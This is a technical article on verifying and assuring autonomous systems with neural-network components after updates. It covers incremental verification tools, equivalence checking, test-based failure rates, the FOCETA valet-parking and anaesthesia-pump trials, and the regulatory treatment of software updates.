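In the best case, a proof took 1.7 seconds instead of 75.5. But with random changes of 10 per cent, IVAN was slower than a fresh proof for four of the five classifiers. Ugare and colleagues argue that even the 2 per cent change alters a network more than rounding or fine-tuning normally does. Their argument is reasonable for small corrections, but the old splits are unlikely to be much use if a team retrains the network from random starting weights.

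A retrained network may also violate its contract, and the team then wants to find a counterexample quickly. In *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the old tree to decide which cases to examine first. On 1,445 problems from 15 altered networks, their tool, Olive, was clearly faster than IVAN when a counterexample existed and about as fast when the property held.

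**Reuse within one version.** A camera network's contract may rest on thousands of small proofs around individual images, and these proofs can share work. Once a tool has proved that a region of neuron values partway through the network is safe, it can store that region. If the values for another image fall inside it, the tool can skip the remaining layers. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) found that reuse can make verification slower. In one set of tests on networks with 1,400 to 8,448 neurons, the existing method ran between 0.86 and 1.91 times as fast as verification without reuse. For a network with ordinary training on small photographs, no stored regions matched. The paper's own version tries a sample of 200 queries first and turns reuse off if it wouldn't help. It ran between 0.98 and 2.10 times as fast as verification without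 reuse.

Verification work can also be reused when the contract changes but the network doesn't. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a solver that records the combinations of neuron states it has ruled out. These stay ruled out if the new contract has a narrower assumption (fewer inputs) and a looser guarantee (fewer forbidden outputs). A network that satisfied the old contract would also satisfy the new one, so the method is useful mainly after a failed or unfinished proof. A team that finds a violation of the 3 m limit could try 4 m without repeating all the work. The measured gain was at most a factor of 1.9.

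Most of these gains are modest compared with how much solvers in general have improved since Reluplex. The largest network in IVAN's tests had fewer than 10,000 neurons, so the results are little evidence about camera networks with millions. Reusing proofs doesn't help with evidence from tests, which the team has to collect again for the new version.

### Comparing the new network with the old one

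A team can check how far the new network's estimates differ from the old network's, instead of checking the new network against its contract directly. Researchers call this equivalence checking or differential verification. On the images that the contract covers, if the old network's error is at most 2.5 m and the two networks' estimates differ by at most 0.5 m, the new network's error is at most 3 m.

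ReluDiff, which Ugare and colleagues describe as the first tool to introduce this idea, calculates such a limit for a region of inputs. Analysing the two networks together can give a much tighter limit than bounding each one separately. Suppose that the old network computes 2x and the new one 2.01x, for x between 0 and 10. Separate bounds put the outputs between 0 and 20 and between 0 and 20.1, so they would allow a difference of up to 20.1. But the difference is always 0.01x, which is at most 0.1.

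This approach suits camera networks in one respect, because the comparison doesn't involve the true distance. The verifier needs only the two networks and a region of pixel values. However, the proof still covers only the regions that engineers can describe.

A greater problem is that improvements count as differences. If the old network overestimated the distance to a lorry by 6 m and the new one gets it right, their estimates differ by 6 m and the check fails. Equivalence checking therefore suits a network compressed to run on a smaller processor better than one retrained to correct its mistakes. After retraining, engineers could require agreement only where the old network is known to be accurate, and check the other regions separately.

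The team can also compare the old and new networks on recorded drives, without measuring any true distances. Suppose the old network's error never exceeded 2.5 m in 2,995 independent approaches, and the two networks' estimates differ by no more than 0.5 m in another 2,995. Each result gives 95 per cent confidence that its limit holds in at least 99.9 per cent of approaches. Together, they give 90 per cent confidence that the new network's error stays within 3 m in at least 99.8 per cent of approaches. This applies to approaches like the recorded ones, in which the new network wasn't controlling the car.

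### Components that keep learning in use

A network that continues to learn while the car is driving can change before anyone can recheck it. The simplest solution is to let it learn only between versions. *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (Esen and Liao, 2023) describes an automated valet parking system in which a monitor detects animals that the object detector misses. The paper proposes collecting images of animals and retraining the detector for the next version. The team can then check the retrained detector like any other replacement.

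If learning has to continue during operation, the contract must hold after every update. One way to ensure this is to limit how much each update can change. *Bounded Coupled AI Learning Dynamics in Tri-Hierarchical Drone Swarms* (Bychkov, 2026) studies a group of drones that learns at three speeds. Each drone adjusts its own controller every 10 to 100 milliseconds, a coordination program learns every 1 to 10 seconds, and a third program adapts the overall strategy every 10 to 100 seconds. One contract limits how far a drone's weights may move in a single update. Another requires the safety-related output for dangerous inputs to stay exactly as it was before learning began.

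The three levels affect each other. When a drone learns, it changes the information that the coordination program receives, even if nothing in the surroundings has changed. If the drone learns every 10 milliseconds and the coordination program every second, up to 100 small changes accumulate each second. Limiting each update doesn't limit the total change over a long flight, so Bychkov also requires a term that continually pulls the weights back towards zero. Under these and other conditions, he proves that the total error stays bounded. He illustrates the result with calculations for 10 to 100 drones, not with flights. In these calculations, breaking a single condition can make the error grow without limit.

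Small updates can quickly use up the braking network's margin. If its error is proven to be at most 2.5 m and its contract allows 3 m, the margin is 0.5 m. If each update can change an estimate by up to 1 mm, the proof covers only 500 updates. With one update per image and 10 images per second, that is 50 seconds of driving.

The team would then need a new proof or a network that stops learning. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) proposes algorithms that repeat the verification during operation and save time by exploiting the connection between successive problems. The team could also use a monitor whose guarantee doesn't depend on the network, like the gate described earlier, but the car may then need its fallback more often.

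### Do unchanged parts really need no new tests?

Vin and colleagues argue in the ScenicProver paper that engineers who analyse a system by components need to retest or reverify only the components that have changed. The substitution argument supports this claim for worst-case proofs, but the claim can be wrong for probabilities estimated from tests.

A measured failure rate, unlike a proof, depends on the mix of situations in the tests. That mix depends on the whole car, because steering and braking determine what the camera sees next. Vin and colleagues' model includes this dependence, so replacing one component can change the probability of every later situation.

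Suppose that the car also steers itself. With the old steering controller, a parked vehicle partly hides the obstacle in 1 per cent of approaches. The network breaks its contract in 5 per cent of these approaches and in 0.05 per cent of those with a clear view. Its overall failure rate is

0.99 × 0.05% + 0.01 × 5% ≈ 0.10%

A new steering controller drives closer to the parked vehicles. It still keeps the car in its lane, as its contract requires, but the obstacle is now partly hidden in 10 per cent of approaches:

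0.90 × 0.05% + 0.10 × 5% ≈ 0.55%

The network is unchanged and the new controller satisfies its contract, but the network now fails more than five times as often. If the team retests only the steering controller, it will keep claiming a success rate of 99.9 per cent when the actual rate is below 99.5 per cent.

A change to the network can also affect a conventional part. A retrained network that often underestimates distances causes more hard braking, which heats the brakes. A failure rate that the supplier measured with cool brakes may then be too low. The same applies to the measured failure rates of monitors and fallbacks.

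The claim remains correct for probabilities that depend only on conditions the other components can't influence. For example, if fog were the only thing that affected the network's accuracy, its measured failure rate would still be valid with a new steering controller, as long as people used the car in the same weather as before.

### How to keep test results valid

Testing each kind of situation separately, as suggested earlier for day and night, also helps the results stay valid when another part changes. In the example, the team could change the steering controller and keep the figures of 0.05 per cent for a clear view and 5 per cent for a partly hidden obstacle. It would only have to count how often each situation now occurs, without measuring the network's error, and recalculate the average.

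Similarly, the confusion matrices for TaxiNet record the network's mistakes separately for each position, heading and lighting condition. Engineers who change the controller can recalculate the probability of failure from the same matrices without running the network again.

This method assumes that the failure rate within each category is the same with the old and new controllers. If the new controller drives so close to parked vehicles that they hide most of the obstacle instead of one corner, the 5 per cent figure no longer applies. The categories therefore have to account for every factor that the controller can change and that affects the network's accuracy. It is difficult to establish that they do so for camera images.

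A rougher calculation needs no separate failure rates. If the new controller makes no situation more than r times as common as before, then

new failure rate ≤ r × old failure rate

In the example, partly hidden obstacles become ten times as common, so the bound is about 1 per cent. This is almost twice the real rate of 0.55 per cent, but it is safe. The formula gives no bound if the new controller leads to situations that never occurred with the old one.

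The team can also write the mix of situations into the contracts. The network's contract could assume that obstacles are partly hidden in at most 2 per cent of approaches, and guarantee a failure rate of at most 0.15 per cent. The steering controller would then have to guarantee the 2 per cent limit. The new controller would break this contract, and the team would discover the problem when checking the controller. With the limit in place, the substitution argument works for probabilities too, provided that the categories are fine enough. However, the team would also have to test each new steering controller in realistic traffic to show that it keeps to the limit.

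If the team can't describe the relevant situations well enough for any of these methods, it has to retest the whole car with the new controller, even if the network hasn't changed.

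## Trials on complete systems, and the safety argument they support

Most of the results so far concern a single network, a simplified vehicle model or an invented example. The European research project FOCETA set out to use contracts on complete systems with both learned and model-based parts. It ran for about three years from October 2020, according to *FOCETA*, the project page of fortiss, a German research institute that took part.

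CORDIS's *Continuous engineering for new-era, complex smart robotics* lists three pillars. The first was to join learned and model-based components through contracts, so that engineers could change a system piece by piece. The second was to adapt the verification techniques of conventional engineering to learned components. The third was to generate parts of a system automatically and in steps, so that they perform well and enforce safety and security.

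### Two design flows and a loop

FOCETA divides development into two flows, one for producing a trustworthy learned component and one for integrating it with conventional components.

In the first flow, engineers train a network, search for its failures, try to prove some of its properties, and use any failures to retrain it. Neural controllers and perception networks need different treatment because only a controller's task is easy to write as a formula.

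In the second flow, engineers write the system's requirements in a restricted form of English with defined terms, and software helps them translate the requirements into logical formulas. All the parts then run together in a simulation. Engineers can replace the model of a part with its real code, and later with real hardware, while the rest stays simulated. The formulas serve as monitors, first in simulation and later in operation. If a monitor records a violation or an unfamiliar situation, the engineers go back to the design and add a requirement or training data.

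A small trial with a simulated car that reads speed-limit signs shows how this loop can expose a bad requirement. The first formula required the car's speed never to exceed the current limit. The car violated it whenever a sign lowered the limit, because no car can slow down instantly. A second formula required that, for a set time after the car detected a new limit, its speed should not exceed that limit by more than a small percentage. The simulation also revealed violations caused by the car itself, whose speed oscillated as it approached a new limit.

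### A car that parks itself

FOCETA's main trial tested an automated valet-parking system in a driving simulator. The driver leaves the car in a drop-off zone, and the car drives itself to a parking space. Esen and Liao, who work for the car-parts supplier Denso, explain that automated driving is easier in a car park than on a public road because engineers can define the car park's layout in detail, and a slow car can quickly reach a safe state by stopping.

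The system has two learned components. One is an object detector that draws three-dimensional boxes around people and vehicles in camera images. The other is a controller that keeps the car on a planned path. The path planner and the emergency brake are conventional programs.

The safety goal is that the car never collides with a pedestrian unless the car is standing still. The operating conditions limit its speed to 2.8 m/s (10 km/h) and its braking to 7 m/s², and require lanes at least 3 m wide and free of snow and ice. The team derived requirements for the individual parts from this goal:

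| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Object detector | Find pedestrians within the safety distance, with a limited position error, a large enough box and the correct velocity |
| Localisation | Measure the car's own position with a limited error |
| Path planner | Keep the safety distance from obstacles |
| Path-following controller | Stay within a set distance of the planned path |
| Emergency brake | Brake fully if the detector reports a pedestrian within the safety distance and a collision is less than a set time away |
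| All parts together | Sense, plan and act within a set time |

These requirements are close to contracts because each one states a guarantee, and some of the assumptions are easy to add. The emergency brake, for example, relies on the detector's position error and the time limit for the whole cycle. But the published table uses letters instead of numbers for the safety distance, the errors and the times, so readers can't check whether the requirements fit together.

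Such a check can be illustrated with made-up numbers. At 2.8 m/s, the car needs 2.8²/14 = 0.56 m to stop. It travels another 0.28 m if a cycle takes 0.1 seconds. A position error of 0.3 m and a path error of 0.2 m bring the total to 1.34 m. If the pedestrian walks towards the car at 1.5 m/s during the half second the car takes to react and stop, the safety distance must be about 2.1 m.

The planner must keep the same safety distance from obstacles. The operating conditions allow parking spaces as narrow as 2.3 m, so two 1.8 m wide cars parked in the middle of neighbouring spaces are only 0.5 m apart. The stopping distance alone is 0.56 m, so the two requirements, taken literally, conflict in the narrowest spaces whatever safety distance the team chose. The team could solve this with a smaller distance for parked cars or one that shrinks as the car slows. Written contracts with numbers would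 have revealed the conflict before anyone ran a simulation.

Ordinary training penalises a predicted box that is too large as well as one that is too small. For safety, the box should cover the whole pedestrian and should not place the pedestrian too far away. To improve the detector, the team therefore trained it with a measure that combines the share of the true box covered by the predicted box with a ratio of distances. Like the contracts derived from system requirements, this measure allows harmless errors. The new detector made about as many accurate predictions as one with standard training but far fewer unsafe ones.

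The test tool OpenSBT then searched for situations in which the complete system fails. It varied conditions such as the time of day, the rain and the type of pedestrian. It scored each run by how close the car came to the pedestrian and how fast the car was moving at that moment, and used the scores to choose further runs. About 30 per cent of the runs were critical. This figure is not an accident rate, because the tool is designed to find failures.

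Another tool looked for patterns in repeated simulations of a scene with two pedestrians. The car never came within 0.5 m of the first pedestrian, and it hit the second only if that pedestrian was a child. Engineers could use this to tighten the detector's guarantee for small pedestrians. They could also make the contract true by assuming that there are no children in the car park, but nobody could rely on that assumption.

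### Following one change

Esen and Liao propose retraining the detector to recognise animals, and they describe this change in enough detail to follow. The detector usually missed animals in the simulated car park because its training data contained none. A monitor called FuzzOD compared the detector's output with estimates of depth and motion from a separate network. It raised the estimated risk when the two did not match, and a shield could then stop the car.

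The paper reports no retrained detector, so it contains no measurement of the work that the change would take.

This change would affect more than the detector. The safety goal and the detector's requirement mention only pedestrians, so a detector that misses a dog violates neither, and the engineers would first have to widen both. The emergency brake also reacts only to pedestrians, so it wouldn't stop for a dog even if the detector found it, and its requirement would have to change too. The planner's requirement already covers obstacles in general, and those for localisation and path following don't depend on what is in front of the car, so worst-case proofs for these three parts would remain valid. If the brake's requirement had covered any solid object from the start, the team would not have to change the brake.

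The team would also have to update the assurance case, which is the structured argument and evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues (2024) automate part of this work in *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus*. Engineers write the argument in Datalog, a logic language in which each rule derives one claim from others. The Evidential Tool Bus (ETB) then runs the necessary test and verification tools, stores their results as evidence and records the claims.

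The top claim is that the valet-parking system is safe. It depends on three others:

- The requirements are valid, and the engineers have translated them into formal specifications.
- The detector, the planner and the control system are each safe.
- The complete system has gone through scenario tests, security monitoring and runtime monitoring.

If the engineers change a requirement, ETB repeats the steps that validate and formalise the requirements, but it repeats the claims about the components only if the formal specifications have changed. Clarifying the wording without changing the meaning would therefore cause little work, while adding animals would affect many more claims. Sorokin and colleagues don't list the scenario tests and the monitoring among the affected claims, but their rules give these steps the same specifications as input, so an engineer would need to repeat them too.

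Suppose the team retrains the detector and all requirements stay the same. Under the published rules, the evidence for the claims about the planner and the control system can remain, because those claims don't depend on the detector. The claims about the detector and the complete system do depend on it, so they need new evidence. This matches the substitution argument for proofs. The rules also rightly require repeating the tests of the complete system, because changing any component can change their results.

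Sorokin and colleagues acknowledge that their study is preliminary. They connected OpenSBT to ETB but left a complete assurance case with all the necessary tools for later, and they didn't measure how much time the automatic updates save. They also didn't prove that individual claims are valid. For example, the published code for the test tool records the testing claim without checking whether OpenSBT's list of failing scenarios is empty, so the claim establishes only that the car was tested.

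### An infusion pump for anaesthesia

FOCETA's second trial was on a pump that gives a patient an anaesthetic during surgery. The pump is meant to keep the patient at a chosen depth of anaesthesia, measured by the bispectral index, a score based on brain waves. Too little of the drug may let the patient wake up, and too much is dangerous.

A recurrent neural network calculates the next dose, taking earlier measurements into account. A second learned component, which was still at the design stage, would monitor the patient's vital signs and estimate the depth of anaesthesia. The anaesthetist makes the final decision about each dose, partly because the researchers didn't expect regulators or users to accept full automation.

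The researchers could not run clinical studies within the project, so they replaced the patient with a mathematical model of how the drug spreads through the body, given the patient's age, weight and sex. A separate program sets the starting dose and the target for each test. The test scenarios come partly from interviews with doctors about the usual steps in an operation.

As part of the trial, the team replaced the controller with a refined version, kept the rest of the simulation unchanged, and required the new version to produce the same results as the old one. The team judged the refinement successful. The published example shows the depth of anaesthesia and the infusion rate for one patient profile.

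This is a sensible way to test a version that should behave identically, such as one that runs on new hardware. It is a weaker test of safety, because the new controller could reproduce the old one's mistakes and still pass. A controller that keeps the patient closer to the target would also fail. A contract could instead require the index to stay within a range for every patient the model covers. Controllers that give different doses could then satisfy it.

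The anaesthetist's role would also need a contract. If the safety argument relies on the anaesthetist to reject a bad dose, it assumes that they will notice it and have time to act. According to the project's description of the job, conditions can be stressful and anaesthetists may look after more than one patient at once. The simulation didn't test whether the assumption holds in those conditions.

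### What the contracts contributed

Contracts were FOCETA's first pillar, but they account for a small part of the published results. In the valet-parking trial, the main findings came from the following methods:

| Finding | Method |
|---|---|
| Limits for each part, derived from the safety goal | Contract-style division of requirements |
| Critical situations in about 30 per cent of generated runs | Search for failures in simulation |
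| Collisions only with child pedestrians in one scene | Pattern search in simulated runs |
| Fewer unsafe boxes around pedestrians | Change in the detector's training |
| Alarms for animals that the detector missed | Runtime monitor |
| List of claims to repeat after a change | Dependency tracking in ETB |

Neither Esen and Liao nor Sorokin and colleagues compose contracts formally or check that one refines another. The division of requirements is still useful without a proof, because the engineers learned from it what to test in each part. But it doesn't show that a car whose parts all pass their tests will meet the safety goal.

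The evidence about the shield is similarly limited. In one simulated scene, it reduced the risk of a collision earlier and more smoothly than the ordinary emergency brake. But the researchers gave the shield the pedestrians' true positions instead of the detector's output, so the result doesn't show how well the shield works when the detector makes mistakes.

CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers the last two years of FOCETA, states that the project "significantly reduces the design and verification time" for systems with learned components. It gives no figure, no comparison with another method and no description of how anyone measured the reduction. The best measurements connected with the project come from Cheng and Yan, who saved most of the verification time for part of one network by reusing old proofs, but these measurements don't show how much time a team would save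 on a whole car.

The project also produced 58 open-access papers, according to CORDIS. CORDIS reports that one valet-parking scenario combined five techniques for requirements and modelling, five for testing during design and five for monitoring or intervention during operation. This shows that engineers can connect many tools in one simulation, but the overall result can't show how much each technique helped because they were all used together.

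A valet-parking system from outside the project relies on contracts much more directly. *Failure-Tolerant Contract-Based Design of an Automated Valet Parking System* (Graebener, Phan-Minh and colleagues, 2021) defines explicit contracts for the system's components and checks them against a Python implementation. The components exchange directives and responses, which lets the system react to failures. For example, a planner could choose another route if a car can't follow the first one. This work suggests that the gap in FOCETA's published results has little to do with parking itself. Contracts are harder to write and check when all the other components depend on information from a camera network.

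### Vanderbilt's toolchain

The US defence research agency DARPA funded similar work through its Assured Autonomy programme. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) describes the programme's aim as continual assurance, with formal methods during design and monitoring during operation.

Vanderbilt University built a set of tools for the programme. *Model-Based Design for CPS with Learning-Enabled Components* (Hartsell, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a shared web-based workspace. Engineers draw the system as connected blocks and can give a block several implementations, such as a conventional program and a neural network. They can then collect training data, train the network, test it in the system and write the safety argument in the same workspace.

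The main benefit is that engineers can trace every result. The toolchain stores each dataset with the configuration that produced it and keeps every earlier version of the design, so engineers can look up which network passed a test, and on what data, and repeat the experiment. Without such records, a team can't be sure whether its evidence applies to the current network or an earlier one.

Hartsell and colleagues tested the tools on a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline along the seabed. A neural network sets the heading from camera images, and a conventional controller moves the fins and the propeller. To produce training data, they ran a conventional planner with access to the pipeline's true position. They ran each experiment twice, once normally and once with random disturbances, so that the data would also include images from bad positions.

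The safety argument for this vehicle has about 100 blocks. Its main goal is that the vehicle avoids hitting the pipeline. A simplified version divides this goal into the claims that the network chooses a safe heading and that the engineers have identified and dealt with the possible dangerous behaviours. Each claim links to its evidence and to the relevant part of the design. The evidence for the network is mainly a statistical analysis of simulated tests. The toolchain can also calculate bounds on a network's outputs, but Hartsell and colleagues say such methods are typically not enough to show that a complete system is safe.

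The toolchain was also used for a physical one-tenth-scale car with a neural controller, a conventional safety controller and a decision module that switches between them. The module's decision rule was partly learned by trial and error. The safety proof for the Simplex architecture depends on this module switching correctly, so a safety argument for the car would need separate evidence that the learned rule does so.

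*Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues, describes a monitor for another braking car. In the simulator, the car approaches a stopped car from about 100 m away at 90 to 100 km/h. One network estimates the distance between them, and a second learned component controls the brakes. The training images show only light rain, up to 20 on the simulator's scale of 0 to 100.

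The monitor uses a network that compresses each image and then reconstructs it. The reconstruction is more accurate for images like those in the training data than for unfamiliar ones. The monitor compares the reconstruction error with errors from images the team had set aside, using the same idea as conformal prediction. It combines several comparisons before raising an alarm, so that a single odd result doesn't stop the car. Karsai and colleagues report few false alarms and short detection delays when the weather or the input changed.

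This monitor checks the contract assumption that the images resemble the training data, not the guarantee about distance. The simulated rain changed the images but not the tyres' grip, so the trial gives no evidence about the vehicle's separate assumption of a dry road.

The Vanderbilt toolchain keeps a better record of where evidence came from, while FOCETA's ETB can identify which steps to repeat after a change. Hartsell and colleagues define no formal contracts. The connections between their software components specify the type of message they carry, but not its meaning.

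### Turning contracts into an assurance case

An assurance case is usually structured as a tree, with the main safety claim at the top and evidence at the bottom. Hartsell and colleagues note that some authorities, including the UK Ministry of Defence, have accepted such arguments for years. Contracts offer a systematic way to build the tree. Each guarantee becomes a claim, and each assumption becomes a condition that the team has to show is met.

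For the braking car in the earlier examples, the main claim is that the car stops before it reaches a stationary obstacle. Below it are claims about the network, the controller and the vehicle. Their assumptions need the following support:

| Assumption | How the team can discharge it |
|---|---|
| Estimates are within 3 m every 0.1 s | The claim about the network |
| Full braking starts with at least 25 m left and continues | The claim about the controller |
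| The speed is at most 20 m/s | A speed limiter with its own claim, or a condition of use |
| There is daylight and the lens is clean | Monitors with a fallback, or a condition of use |
| The road is dry | A condition of use, or a new calculation for wet roads |
| The obstacle is at least 27 m away when it comes into view | Data about roads and traffic, or a lower speed near places that hide obstacles |

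Composition removes the first two assumptions, and the rest stay in the contract for the whole car. Some of these can become instructions or limits on the car's use, but a driver can't ensure that obstacles are visible from 27 m away. The table shows that the team still has to deal with this risk.

The safety case needs one more claim, that the composed contract refines the contract for the whole car. A program can check this claim. If the claims hold only with some probability, the team also has to calculate the probability that the top-level claim holds, as ScenicProver does when it generates an assurance case.

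FOCETA's published safety argument doesn't check whether one component's guarantees satisfy another's assumptions. Sorokin and colleagues use claims, strategies and links between them, but leave out the standard notation's element for assumptions. Their rule for the components requires only that the detector, the planner and the control system each be safe. If the detector guaranteed an error of at most 3 m but the brake assumed an error of at most 1 m, each could meet its own specification, and the rule would accept the combination. The argument would not reveal this mismatch, though tests of the whole car might.

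Vanderbilt's notation lets engineers attach assumptions to any part of the argument. Writing an assumption down makes it visible to a reviewer but doesn't show that it holds. With contracts, every assumption must either match a guarantee elsewhere or appear among the conditions for the whole system.

A contract-based case would also make updates easier to review. If a retrained network still meets its contract, a reviewer can focus on the new evidence for the network and on any test results the new version may have invalidated.

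### What approval bodies ask after an update

Two sets of rules show how regulators treat such changes. Both apply to learned components, but neither requires formal contracts or gives them special status.

UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, covers software updates for road vehicles in countries that apply it. Manufacturers need an approved process for managing updates. For each update, the process must identify which other systems depend on the updated system, and whether the update affects a system that already has type approval, the official permission to sell that type of vehicle. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer must return to the authority, which may extend the approval or ask for a new one.

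The regulation has no special rules for neural networks, so a retrained braking network counts as an ordinary software update. Contracts could help the manufacturer find the dependencies between parts, because they state what each part needs from the others. However, the regulation leaves the method to the manufacturer, and a proof that the new network's contract refines the old network's contract doesn't exempt the update from assessment.

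The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices get permission for certain changes in advance. Under its guidance on devices with AI, finalised in December 2024, the manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes, explains how the manufacturer will collect data and retrain, test and release new versions, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make these changes without a new submission each time, as long as it follows the plan.

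For the infusion pump, a plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain the controller on data from more patients if the new version passes tests with limits fixed in advance. This resembles replacing a component under a contract, because the manufacturer and the FDA agree on the conditions before they see the new version. But the FDA's limits normally apply to measured performance, and the plan need not contain separate assumptions and guarantees for the pump, the controller and the patient monitor. A manufacturer could include formal contracts in its evidence, but it would still have to justify the tests and the data.

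Work on standards may bring the two approaches closer together. CORDIS reports that FOCETA contributed its valet-parking case as an example to ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles. This doesn't mean that the specification adopted FOCETA's contracts.

### How close is this to ordinary engineering practice?

A group of specialists in verification and robotics expects progress to take a long time. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) reports on a June 2024 workshop with 30 participants. It describes clear interfaces and contracts between symbolic reasoning, machine learning and low-level control as essential but still underdeveloped. It also says that turning results about individual neural networks into guarantees for a whole system is an open problem.

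Their roadmap places the goals in three periods:

| Period | Examples of goals |
|---|---|
| Next 10 years | Shared test cases, common terminology, templates for evidence |
| 10 to 20 years | Languages for component contracts, automatic generation of monitors, reusable patterns for assurance cases, tools that work together |
| More than 20 years | Systems that verify themselves, broad acceptance by regulators |

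Read literally, the middle row is too pessimistic, because Pacti already computes with component contracts, ScenicProver has a language for contracts with probabilities, and several tools generate monitors from formulas. But Farrell and colleagues mean languages that can express the particular uncertainties of autonomous systems and work across many kinds of application. Pacti and ScenicProver each cover only part of this.

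The dates reflect the judgement of workshop participants rather than a forecast based on measured progress. The technical work may well go faster, since AI assistants have already sped up work on a leading network verifier and on ScenicProver's drone proofs. They can help less with the slower parts of the roadmap, where companies still have to agree on what the terms in a contract mean, collect evidence from real roads and hospitals, and persuade regulators to accept it.
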